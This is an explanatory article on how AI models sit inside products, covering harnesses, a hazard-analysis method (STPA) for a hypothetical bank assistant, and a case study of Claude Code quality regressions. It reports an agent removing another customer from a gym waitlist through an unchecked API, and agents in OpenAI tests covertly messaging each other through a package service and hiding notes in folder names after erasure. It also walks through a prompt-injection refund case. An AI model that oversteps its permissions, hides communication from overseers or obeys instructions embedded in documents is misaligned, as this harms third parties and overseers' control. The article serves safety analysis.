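# AI models as components of products: where failures arise and where oversight can be placed

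## What surrounds a model in a product, and how this arrangement came about

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a trained network that turns an input, usually text, into an output. It runs only when other software calls it. Most people use one through a chat app, a coding tool or a company's help window, where ordinary software adds instructions to the user's words, looks up information, screens for misuse, carries out actions and controls what appears on the screen. This surrounding software is the product layer.

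Several companies usually share the work of providing an AI product. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model, and a product builder puts it into a product. Sometimes the developer is also the product builder, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, often hosts the model and sells product builders access to it. The same model can therefore appear in many places, or surfaces, with different software around it in each. When something goes wrong on one surface, the fault may lie in the model or in the product layer, and the people who can fix each may work for different companies.

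### One message, from keyboard to reply

A hypothetical bank has an assistant in its phone app. The bank rents the model through a cloud platform and has not trained one itself. A customer types, "Why did you charge me £35 on Tuesday?"

The text box is part of the interface, which is everything the user sees and touches. The app sends the customer's login with the question, so the bank's software identifies the customer from the login and doesn't have to rely on the message.

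The next component may be a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that labels inputs or outputs. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the classifiers around the model detect potential misuse and keep the model from responding. The invented bank's classifier uses more ordinary labels, such as "account question", "complaint" and "possible fraud". A router, software that picks one of several models to answer a request, then sends routine questions to a cheap model and complaints to an expensive one. OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT with GPT-5 in 2025.

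The harness is the part of the product layer that runs the model as an agent. It first assembles the model's input. The system prompt comes first and contains standing instructions that the customer normally never sees, such as the assistant's name, the bank's tone and a ban on investment advice. Descriptions of the tools follow. A tool is a function that the bank's software can run when the model's output calls for it, such as a search of past transactions. The harness also adds the conversation so far, because the model keeps no record of it between calls. The customer's eight-word message comes last.

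All this goes to the cloud platform through an API, the interface that other software uses to call the model. The model first returns a short piece of text naming the transaction search and a date, instead of an answer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), a language model can only "emit text" out of the box, and another process has to follow any instructions in that text. Here that process is the harness, which checks that this customer may see this account, runs the search, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. The model then returns a sentence about an overdraft fee, which another classifier may check before the interface displays it.

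The customer saw one question and one answer, but the model ran twice, on text that the customer mostly hadn't written. In longer tasks the loop can repeat hundreds of times. A model whose outputs determine the next step in such a loop is called an agent. The harness checks permissions in ordinary code, so it would have refused the search if the model's output had named somebody else's account.

### From an API to agents

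The arrangement dates from June 2020, when OpenAI began to sell access to its GPT-3 models through an API. OpenAI (2020) described a general "text in, text out" interface and gave three reasons for offering it instead of publishing the models. Sales would pay for research, the models were too large for most firms to run, and OpenAI could adjust or withdraw access if an application caused harm. OpenAI reviewed applications before they went live, asking among other things how open-ended they were and who would use them. It also listed constraints that could make an application safer, including a human in the loop, content filters, limits on length and topic, and active monitoring. All of these sit in the product layer, since GPT-3 had very little safety training and there was hardly anywhere else to put a control.

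Later that year OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products, an early case of one company's model becoming a component in another's software.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022, putting a chat window on a model fine-tuned from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. OpenAI (2022) counted an external content filter as part of the interface from the start. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, later told the investment firm a16z that the API and ChatGPT were "fundamentally the same technology", with perhaps a small difference from reinforcement learning on human feedback, in which people's rankings of answers steer the training. That suggests the interface did much to make ChatGPT popular, though training may also have contributed. In one of OpenAI's launch examples, the models were asked about Columbus coming to the United States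 in 2015. ChatGPT pointed out that he could not have done so, while its sibling model InstructGPT accepted the premise.

ChatGPT gained tools and retrieval in 2023. In March OpenAI announced plugins from twelve outside companies, including Expedia and Slack, and added its own web browser and code interpreter. It also published the code for a retrieval plugin, which searches a person's or organisation's documents and copies the best-matching passages into the conversation. ChatGPT's software put the documentation of each enabled plugin into the model's input as text, and the model's output could then call the plugin. OpenAI built limits into its own tools, so the browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the interpreter ran code in a sandbox with no internet access. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI* (2023) lists what OpenAI added over the following months, including custom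 instructions in July and conversations with uploaded files in October.

The tools of 2023 mostly supported a conversation. With the agents of 2025 and 2026, the conversation is often just the instruction that starts the work. Anthropic's Claude Code, from early 2025, runs in a programmer's terminal and edits the code there. By June 2026, the payments company Stripe had reported in Anthropic's launch announcement that Fable 5 made a change across a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Office work has also moved toward agents. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Duet, a "proactive" agent meant to rival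 Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026).

### Compound systems, or the model as the product

Researchers disagreed early on about whether this surrounding software would last. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) argued that it would. The paper defined a compound AI system as one that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", which may be repeated calls to models, retrievers or external tools. A model, by contrast, is only a statistical model, such as a network that predicts the next piece of text. Compound systems were already common. At the data company Databricks, where some of the group worked, colleagues had found that 60% of applications using language models relied on some form of retrieval, and 30% on chains of several steps.

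"The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems" begins with a cost argument. In its hypothetical example, the best model solves 30% of the problems in a coding contest, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. Sampling many answers from the existing model and testing each one might raise it to 80%. Google's AlphaCode 2 used this method. It generated up to a million candidate programs for a problem, filtered them, and matched the 85th percentile of human contestants.

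Developers also had reasons to build systems around models that had less to do with scores. Training fixes what a model has learned, so newer facts must come from search. A model also learns from its whole training dataset, so the surrounding system has to limit each answer to the files that a particular user may open. Training can't come close to guaranteeing that a model will avoid a given behaviour, but a developer can filter its outputs. And a single model has one price and one level of quality, which can't suit both autocomplete, which must cost almost nothing, and a legal opinion, for which a client would gladly pay a few dollars. FrugalGPT, a router, learned from a small set of examples which models to send each input to, and cut costs by up to 90% while matching the quality of the best single service.

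Zaharia and colleagues acknowledged that the extra parts create new problems. An agent that takes a variable number of steps is hard to debug, and adding a content filter to a chatbot can create security holes that the chatbot alone did not have. The general view nonetheless persisted. In a survey of the field, Chen, Ye and Wang (2025) wrote that compound systems can do far more than any single model.

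Alexander Doria took the other side in *The Model is the Product*, published on his blog Vintage Data in March 2025. Doria works at Pleias, a small company that trains models, so he had some stake in the answer. He argued that making general models bigger was yielding too little for its cost, while reinforcement learning had become good at teaching models entire tasks. He also argued that the price of model output was falling so fast that developers could not sustain a business by selling it. They would have to move into applications by training the application's functions into the model. He wrote that most startups that claimed to sell agents were really selling workflows, in which ordinary code fixes the order of the steps. A model trained for the whole task would make that code unnecessary. He called this "displacing complexity", because developers would deal with the hard cases during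 training and deployment would become simple.

Doria's main example was OpenAI's Deep Research, released the month before, which searches the web and writes long reports with sources. He insisted that OpenAI had trained a new model that searched "internally, without any external calls, prompts or orchestration", rather than wrapping software around an existing one.

OpenAI's Deep Research is the best example of the model as the product, but it still relied on tools and product decisions outside the model. The DeepLearning.AI article *Agents Go Deep* reports that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to use a browser and Python tools, and using a browser requires external calls. Through training, the model learned to judge what to search for, which link to follow and how to change course. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*,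 the product's leads contrast end-to-end training with "rigid operational graphs", but the same account treats citations and the questions that clarify a request as product decisions.

Doria's commercial forecast looks shakier. He quoted Naveen Rao of Databricks, who also co-wrote the compound-systems essay, predicting that every developer of closed models would stop selling API access within two or three years. That deadline has not yet passed, but Anthropic offered Fable 5 through its API on the day of launch. Doria also expected specialised models, whereas Fable 5 is a general model that is strong at coding, finance and vision.

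Training can absorb only so much. Andriy Burkov, whom Willison (2025) quoted that April, pointed out that reinforcement learning works only where someone can attach a reward to the result. For a long time this limited it to mathematics, logic and code, with factual questions that take several searches to answer added more recently. Within months, the environments Patel described extended it to browsers and spreadsheets. It is harder to score whether the invented bank handled a complaint as its own policy requires, and only the bank has the cases.

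The two essays conflict less than their titles suggest. Doria's argument is strong against the first of the 2024 reasons, that clever engineering gains more for the money than training does, but it barely affects the others. However good the model becomes, its training data won't include today's account balance, and the database still has to enforce rules about who may read that balance.

### How functions move into the model

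Both essays describe one stage in a longer exchange of ideas between models and the systems built around them. In *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) call the process that Doria noticed "system-to-model innovation". Developers take what they learned from a compound system and build it into a model's training or architecture, so that the model does the job without the extra components. Models also lead to new systems. When a new model has new abilities, people build new systems around it, and those systems supply the next round of ideas for training.

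The two CSET researchers needed a sharper boundary than the 2024 definition to describe what moves between the model and the rest of the system, so they based it on training. Any number of parts that learn together in a single training routine count as one model. If anything outside that routine transforms the data, even a template that rewords the user's question, the whole is a compound system. By this test, OpenAI's GPT-4, which was rumoured to contain eight "expert" networks, would be one model if the mechanism that chooses among the experts was trained together with them, and a compound system if OpenAI trained the pieces separately.

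Step-by-step reasoning is the clearest of their cases. Users discovered that language models gave better answers when prompted to reason in steps, and builders added this instruction to their templates. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to reason this way, which made the instruction unnecessary. In an older case, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to estimate who was winning. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, merged them into a single network and beat AlphaGo 100 games to none. In both programs, the procedure that looks ahead through possible moves stayed outside the network.

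Pokémon provides a more recent example. In 2025 Anthropic streamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet trying and failing to finish Pokémon Red. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, that model needed an overlay to make sense of the pixelated world, and it still had to work out the character's position again after every move. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had completed FireRed, the 2004 remake, from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. The two games are different, but Anthropic says earlier Claude models also struggled with FireRed, even with harnesses that gave them additional tools.

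The model still needed a harness, which Anthropic calls "minimal" and "vision-only", to capture the screen and press the buttons. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero still used a search procedure, and Deep Research still used a browser. In the invented bank, the model could also take over working out what the customer means and choosing which records to search, but the records and the code that opens them would have to stay outside it.

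### Thin layers

As functions move into the model, the layer around it can become thin, with little code and no model of its own. People in the industry call such products wrappers, usually disparagingly. Doria's example was Claude Code, which he described as a minimal terminal integration. The code editor Cursor had a thicker layer, which included its own small model for completing lines.

Google's launch of Gemini in 2023 suggests that even a thin layer around a model can matter. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Gemini scored 83.7% and GPT-4 scored 86.4% when their prompts contained five worked examples. Google also reported a score of 90.04% for Gemini, achieved without retraining. A short routine sampled 32 reasoned answers to each question and returned the most common one if enough of them agreed; otherwise it used an answer produced without the reasoning. This put Gemini ahead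 of GPT-4, but Zaharia and colleagues noted that people questioned whether it was fair to compare 32 calls to Gemini with a single call to GPT-4.

An anecdote from Doria also suggests that how well a product works depends on more than its model. He wrote that Claude 3.7 worked perfectly in Claude Code, while Cursor struggled with the same model and several of its heavy users cancelled their subscriptions. This is one observer's impression from the first weeks after release, and it does not establish the cause. Cursor's software may have interfered with the model, or Anthropic may have trained the model on tools like those in Claude Code.

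The layer has this influence because it supplies most of the input that a model's output depends on, and it determines which outputs turn into actions. If the invented bank adds one sentence to its system prompt telling the assistant never to discuss refunds, thousands of conversations change by the next morning. If the bank replaces the read-only transaction search with a tool that can also move money, possibly by editing a single line of configuration, the assistant can do far more harm.

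Developers can move controls into or out of a model, as they do with other functions. Schiestle and Imbrie describe how researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, found patterns inside language models that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and could add or subtract these patterns while a model was running. This control was a separately learned component applied from outside the model. The researchers then turned the idea into a training method called circuit breakers, which locates the internal patterns of harmful behaviour and alters the model so that they no longer lead to harmful output. According to CSET, this method was more robust than training a model to refuse and reduced helpfulness only slightly. OpenAI also put a control inside the model when it trained Deep Research to resist malicious instructions on the web pages it reads, an attack known as prompt injection.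 For Fable 5, Anthropic instead put its strictest checks on misuse in classifiers outside the model.

Moving a control between a product's code and its model changes what kind of control it is. A product builder can read a rule in its own code, test it and change it the same afternoon, whereas a trained tendency arrives with the model, works most of the time, and may shift with the next version. Controls can also disappear in the move without anyone choosing to remove them. Suppose the invented bank's first assistant was a workflow whose code verified the customer's identity, fetched the account, and then called the model to word a reply. Nobody had to write a rule against fetching accounts for unverified customers, because the order of the steps already prevented it. If the bank replaces the workflow with an agent that chooses its own steps, that protection is gone until someone rebuilds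 it, most safely inside the tool that fetches accounts.

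## Mapping a product: who can see, change and stop each part

When the invented bank replaced its workflow with an agent, it lost a protection that no document had listed. To notice such a loss before its customers do, a bank can list everyone and everything that acts on the product, what each can do, and how each learns what happened. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for turning this information into a map and searching it for ways the product could cause harm. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) teaches the method to engineers, and companies use it for aircraft, cars and railways. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to an AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company.

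### Accidents in which nothing broke

Engineers have traditionally divided a system into parts, estimated how often each part fails, and combined the estimates. Leveson and Thomas accept this method for older electromechanical equipment but point out that it assumes parts behave the same alone as together, with no feedback loops between them. It also assumes that failures follow a probability distribution, which isn't true of software or people.

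One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut off the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but nobody wrote it into the software's requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. But the programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. Although every part worked as its designers intended, the software registered the noise as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

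A rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. On Washington State's car ferries, the motion of the ferry triggered the device, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived.

STPA therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, issues commands to a process and gets feedback about it. The commands depend on the controller's picture of the process, which comes from the feedback and from its designers' assumptions. (The handbook calls this picture a "process model", a term unrelated to trained networks.) Thomas (2024) uses this loop to explain the lander's crash. Vibration of the legs produced a touchdown signal, so the software's picture was that the craft had landed, and it issued the unsafe command to disable the thrusters while the craft was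 still in the air. A broken sensor could have led to the same command, so the method covers broken parts too.

### Losses, hazards and where to draw the edge

Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable, from a death to a leak of private data. The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Separating hazards from losses helps them focus on what the designers can influence. For example, the operators of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material, but they can't control where the wind would carry it.

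The invented bank's assistant now answers customers, reads account records and can issue refunds. The bank's analysts might start with three losses: the bank or a customer loses money, private account details reach the wrong person, or a customer is harmed by relying on a wrong answer. The hazards could then be that the system pays a refund the bank doesn't owe, withholds one it does owe, shows one customer's records to another, or misstates a balance or fee.

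"The model obeys text in a document" is a cause, so it does not belong on this list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook other causes. They suggest no more than about seven to ten hazards, all describing the whole system. Mylius was less strict. He had 18 hazards, and the four he printed all begin with "LLM agent".

A hazard can be restated as a constraint, such as "the system must not pay a refund that the bank doesn't owe." If the system pays one anyway, a second constraint requires the bank to detect the payment and limit the damage.

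The analysts also have to decide where the system ends. The handbook advises including whatever the designers have some control over. For the bank, that means the system prompt, the harness, the tools, the staff and the choice of model, but not the model's training. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) calls this boundary relative, because an agent that one company has finished and checked, guardrails included, can become a component in somebody else's system. The model's developer can't do the bank's analysis in advance, and it has no way of knowing that the bank has connected the model to a refund tool. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on prompts, connected tools and other downstream software.

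### Who controls what

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, with separate arrows for commands and feedback. Mylius needed 14 entities to describe one in-house agent and its surroundings, including two monitoring models, a human auditor, and a team that could shut everything down.

In the invented bank, a customer's message or upload passes through the harness to the model, which can call the refund tool. The tool instructs the bank's ledger, and the ledger's confirmation travels back the same way. Bank staff oversee the harness by writing the system prompt, setting refund limits and reading logs. The cloud platform runs the model, and the developer supplies new versions of it.

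The table shows what each party can do, assuming that the platform works like Amazon Bedrock.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own training and tests, but none of the bank's prompts, replies or logs | Later versions of the model, and the conditions for access to it | Nothing at the bank directly; it has to go through the platform |
| Cloud platform | Prompts and replies, as far as the model's terms and the bank's settings allow, but not the ledger | Capacity, rate limits and the features on offer | Some individual requests, and the bank's access to one model or all of them |
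| Bank | Conversations, tool calls, refunds and complaints, but not the model's training | System prompt, tools, permissions, refund limits and choice of model | A refund before it is paid, the refund tool, or the whole assistant |
| Customer | Their own messages, the replies and their own statement | What they type and upload | The conversation; a wrong charge only by complaining |

The entries for the developer and the platform are based largely on Amazon's own documentation. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer can't enter, so the developer has no access to logs, prompts or completions. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may suspend a customer who breaks the terms or doesn't respond to enquiries. How much Amazon itself keeps and reads depends on each model's retention rules.

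The bank sees every refund but can't retrain the model. The developer can, but it sees none of the bank's conversations, so if the model has a habit that causes bad refunds, the developer will learn of it from this product only if the bank reports it. On the map, this is a missing feedback arrow from the bank to the developer. The bank can add it by finding out whom to contact and deciding who will report problems.

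### Four ways for a command to go wrong

In the third step, the analysts take each command on the map and consider four ways it could cause a hazard: nobody gives it, somebody gives it when they shouldn't, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon.

The bank's refund command could fail by not paying a customer who is owed money, or by paying a refund the bank never owed. A timing error could pay the same refund twice if the ledger's first confirmation arrives late and the harness tries again. Duration makes little sense for a single payment, but it does apply to the permission behind the payment, which might stay open after the dispute has closed. Mylius likewise marks some cells of his grid as not applicable.

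The same four questions apply to safeguards. In Mylius's analysis, the team that can shut down the agent may act too late after an attempted theft of code, shut it down when nothing has happened, or leave it off for too long. The bank's equivalent is the platform's power to suspend access. Amazon sends its enquiries to the email address on the customer's account and may suspend access if nobody replies. If that address belongs to an engineer who has left the bank, the bank could lose its assistant because nobody read the message, even though the platform and the model were both working normally.

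At this stage, the team does not consider how likely these events are or whether a safeguard already prevents them. Otherwise, it might cross out "refund paid when none is owed" because someone is sure that the harness checks for it.

### A refund that nobody approved

The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe command could come about. Suppose a customer of the invented bank disputes a £480 charge from a furniture shop and uploads a letter from the shop as evidence. The letter includes the line "Refund approved, please process today", which the shop's manager wrote for the shop's accounts team. The harness extracts the letter's text and adds it to the input, and the model returns a call to the refund tool for £480. The harness checks that the customer owns the account and that the amount is under the £500 limit. Both checks pass, so the bank refunds the customer, and two days later the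 shop does too.

This is a prompt injection, even though there was no attacker, because the model treated text in a document as an instruction. A dishonest customer could put the same line in a forged letter and get the same result.

The analysts work backwards from the payment. The assistant's output depended entirely on its input, which contained the word "approved" but didn't show who had approved what, because the harness had pasted the letter in as plain text. The system prompt made this worse because it included an instruction to process approved refunds promptly. That instruction was sensible when only bank staff could add an approval to a conversation, but another team later added document uploads and nobody reread the prompt.

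The harness confirmed whose account it was, which is enough to show someone their own records but not to give them a refund. The refund tool didn't require an approval number because its programmers assumed the harness had already checked for one, while the harness's programmers assumed the tool would check.

Lu and Bengio describe a similar case, in which an Australian asked an agent running on Claude whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system's API did not check who was allowed to cancel a reservation. It removed the person at the front of the queue and could not undo this when the user objected. Lu and Bengio classify removing another customer to improve the user's place as a failure of the model, and the missing check as a failure of the system. Either a better-behaved model or a stricter API would have protected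 the other customer.

The invented bank also lacked feedback that might have exposed the error. Its reviewers saw only refunds above £500. The bank looked for problems by counting complaints, and a customer who has received £480 too much has little reason to complain. The accounts team would find the mistake when it reconciled its disputes at the end of the month.

Some causes are organisational. In one of Mylius's scenarios, a team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because the company wants its research finished, and the security staff lack the authority to insist. At the bank, the manager who can switch off refunds might also have a target for the number of disputes the assistant closes.

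Analysts following the handbook's method also consider how a correct command could fail to take effect. For example, the bank's staff might notice the pattern and remove the refund tool, but conversations already under way would keep the old list of tools until they end. Mylius describes a similar case in which the harness orders a reset of an agent's memory, but a bug leaves some of it intact and nothing checks that the memory is gone.

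Each cause creates a requirement, and the table shows who can meet it. The bank can make the refund tool require an approval from its own disputes system, send reviewers a sample of small refunds, and end open conversations when it withdraws a tool. Only the developer can change how the original model was trained to treat instructions in documents. The platform can do little, because a real approval and a mistaken one could look identical in the traffic.

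### What the developer can still do in four arrangements

The developer's row in the table would change if the bank's customers accessed the model another way. Suppose the developer finds that its latest model often treats the word "approved" in an uploaded letter as permission to pay.

In its own app, the developer writes the system prompt, runs the tools and manages the user accounts. If this happens there, the developer can remove the refund tool that afternoon, filter uploads, warn users, and search past conversations for other cases as far as its privacy rules allow.

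When a product builder calls the model directly through the developer's API, the builder takes over the prompt, tools, interface and user accounts. The developer can no longer withdraw a tool, and it usually doesn't know who the end users are. It still runs the model, so it can run classifiers on the traffic, limit the rate of requests, or cut off a builder. A call to a refund tool may pass through the developer's servers, but the developer can't see whether any money moved.

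The company that bills for a model may not be the one that runs it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares two ways Amazon sells Claude. With the service of that name, Amazon handles logins and billing, while Anthropic runs the model, sets the rate limits and processes the inputs and outputs, as it does with its own API. With Bedrock, Amazon does all of this itself.

On Bedrock, the developer also can no longer see the traffic, apply its own rate limits or cut off a builder directly. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that its staff have no access to the infrastructure that runs the model. The developer can still release a new version and set conditions. For example, AWS's *Data retention* lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as models whose developer requires that human review be possible, although the reviewers work for Amazon. The developer may not even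 get statistics. One version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says Amazon may share anonymised classifier metrics with developers, but the version for its European cloud does not mention this. To find the refund fault, the developer would have to rely on its own tests, on other surfaces, or on a bank contacting it.

With downloadable weights, the developer publishes the trained network and the product builder runs a copy. The developer has no technical means to update, monitor or withdraw that copy, so it can influence the copy's use only through the training it did before release, the licence, and any advice it publishes. The builder can also retrain the copy in ways that weaken its safety training. Amazon Bedrock retains traffic flagged by classifiers for most of OpenAI's models, but it exempts the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, possibly because someone who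 wanted to misuse them could run them elsewhere.

If the invented bank ran its own copy of the model, no supplier could suspend it or replace the version the bank had tested. But the bank would have to do all the monitoring that the platform or developer had done before.

### Claude inside Microsoft's Copilot

A product's brand often doesn't show which arrangement the product uses. Claude is one of the models in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Microsoft describes Anthropic as its subprocessor, meaning that Anthropic handles data on Microsoft's behalf, under Microsoft's oversight and terms. Previously, customers who wanted Claude had to accept separate terms from Anthropic.

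In Copilot, Claude runs outside Azure, Microsoft's cloud, while OpenAI's models run inside it. The advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that customers' data goes from Azure to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the United States. Microsoft therefore runs the product and sets the terms, but Anthropic runs the model. This arrangement is closer to direct API access than to Bedrock.

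Customers have some power to stop this, but they can easily misjudge how much. Microsoft gives administrators a setting for Claude in Copilot's Office apps that is separate from the general setting for Anthropic as a subprocessor. Switching off the Office setting does not affect Claude in other parts of Copilot, so an administrator who used only that setting would be wrong to report that Claude was off throughout Copilot.

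Apple says it custom-built the models behind its new Siri in collaboration with Google. Kitson (2026), in *Gemini technology won't be directly built into Siri AI*, reports that Apple insists the assistant contains no Gemini software. The most capable of these models runs in Google Cloud, but according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps complete control of the software there, and its devices trust only software it has approved.

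### What the method leaves to judgement

STPA helps analysts list unsafe commands more than it helps them explain how those commands arise. An analyst still has to think of possibilities like the furniture shop's letter, and paths missing from the map are the hardest to find. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal structure for this step, partly because new practitioners can get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

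AI agents are good at finding such paths. Lu and Bengio describe how, in May 2026, agents in supposedly separate tests at OpenAI discovered that they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a service for installing software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. When OpenAI rebuilt the service and erased the notes, the agents wrote new ones in folder names. An analyst could easily have drawn Artifactory only as a source of downloads. Still, Mylius had described a similar scenario in 2025, in which an agent hides notes in ordinary files so that they survive a memory reset. A careful analyst can find this kind of path with STPA, but the method can't guarantee it.

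The analysis also doesn't give probabilities. It shows that a letter can trigger a refund, but not how often this will happen. Mylius replies that data on the risks of frontier AI are too sparse for reliable numbers. That is a fair answer for the theft of an AI company's secrets, but a weaker one for a bank with thousands of conversations a day, which can test the assistant with misleading letters and count the results.

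Most of the evidence that STPA beats other methods comes from people involved with it. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. Thomas also helped write up a pilot at Google on the reliability of online services, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. According to that account, the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if Google had done it at the outset. Mylius applied STPA to an AI system, but he worked from a published sketch without access to a real system, and he acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He recommends that AI companies try STPA on a single threat with one or two people and track the cost.

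A map can also go out of date even if the bank changes nothing. Bedrock still accepts a setting called "provider_data_share", which gives Amazon permission to pass prompts and replies to the model's developer. Amazon now labels it a legacy setting and shares nothing. If the invented bank had based its map on the setting's name, the map would show the developer receiving the bank's traffic, and staff might wrongly rely on the developer to review it.

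## Tracing a fault to the model or to the software around it

A map of a product shows every part that could have caused a bad reply, but not which one did. Users usually can't tell either. If a coding assistant becomes forgetful, the cause may be a worse new model or a bug in the code that passes the conversation to it, and both look the same to the user.

### A procedure for finding the layer

Engineers can narrow the search for a fault by trying to reproduce one bad reply while changing one thing at a time. Suppose customers of the invented bank complain that the assistant has started promising unapproved refunds "within five days". Over the previous weekend, the bank added a line to the system prompt, rewrote the fees page that the assistant's search tool returns, and moved to a new version of the model.

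The engineers begin by finding the exact input that led to one of these promises. They need everything the harness sent to the model: the system prompt, tool descriptions, search results and earlier messages, along with the model's version and settings. The copy of the prompt in the bank's code is not enough, because other software may add to it before it reaches the model. The engineers can find the full input only if the bank was recording inputs before the complaint arrived.

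They then send the recorded input to the model through the API, bypassing the app, the router and the classifiers. They do this many times because a model can give different replies to the same input. If a fault appears in a share p of replies, the chance of missing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault in 5% of replies, that chance is about 36% with 20 runs and falls below 5% with 59. The bank's engineers make 60 runs and find the promise in 18 replies, so the cause must lie in the input, the settings or the model. If the promise had never appeared, they would have looked at whatever the replay left out, such as code that rewrites replies before the app displays them.

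Next, they change one layer at a time and keep the rest as recorded. With the old page about fees, 17 of 60 replies still contain the promise. With the old system prompt, none do. The engineers put the new prompt back and remove its lines one by one, a technique called ablation. The promise disappears only when they remove the line they added at the weekend, "Reassure customers that we will put things right." (Ablation can miss a cause if two lines each produce the fault on their own, because removing either one changes nothing. It helps to try suspicious lines alone in an otherwise bare prompt as well.)

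The last step is to compare model versions. With the new line in place, the old version makes the promise in 1 of 60 replies and the new version makes it in 18 of 60. The fault therefore comes from the line and the new version together. An engineer who only compared versions would have blamed the model, and one who stopped after the ablation would have blamed the prompt. The bank can delete the line that day and tell the developer that the new version tends to turn reassurance into promises.

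### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In March 2026, users of Claude Code began to complain that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three separate changes in the product layer. These changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents. Anthropic says it could confirm immediately that its API was unaffected, which meant the fault had to be in the software around the models.

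| Change | In effect, 2026 | Models affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse coding, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

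Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. A notice in the product explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept medium effort even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff, and it now uses high effort or above by default.

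The bug came from an attempt to save time and computation. Claude Code resends the conversation with every request, normally including the model's earlier reasoning, so that later steps can draw on its reasons for each edit. To avoid reprocessing this text, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy in a cache and discard it after a period without use. If a user came back after more than an hour, the servers had to process everything again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme case of a conversation of 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), where the first message after the break would use up a significant share of the user's allowance.

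Anthropic's engineers decided to shorten the conversation at that point. The cached copy was already gone, so removing old reasoning would leave the servers less to process. Claude Code was supposed to do this once, on the first request after the break, and then go back to sending the full reasoning. Instead, every request for the rest of the session carried an instruction to delete all the reasoning except the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was partway through using a tool, that message started a new turn, and even the reasoning from the current task was deleted.

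The model kept editing code with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The deletions also stopped later requests from using the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. How a harness handles past reasoning can greatly affect a model's performance. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserves reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, but 62.7% with the default one.

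The faulty change passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One changed how messages queued on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

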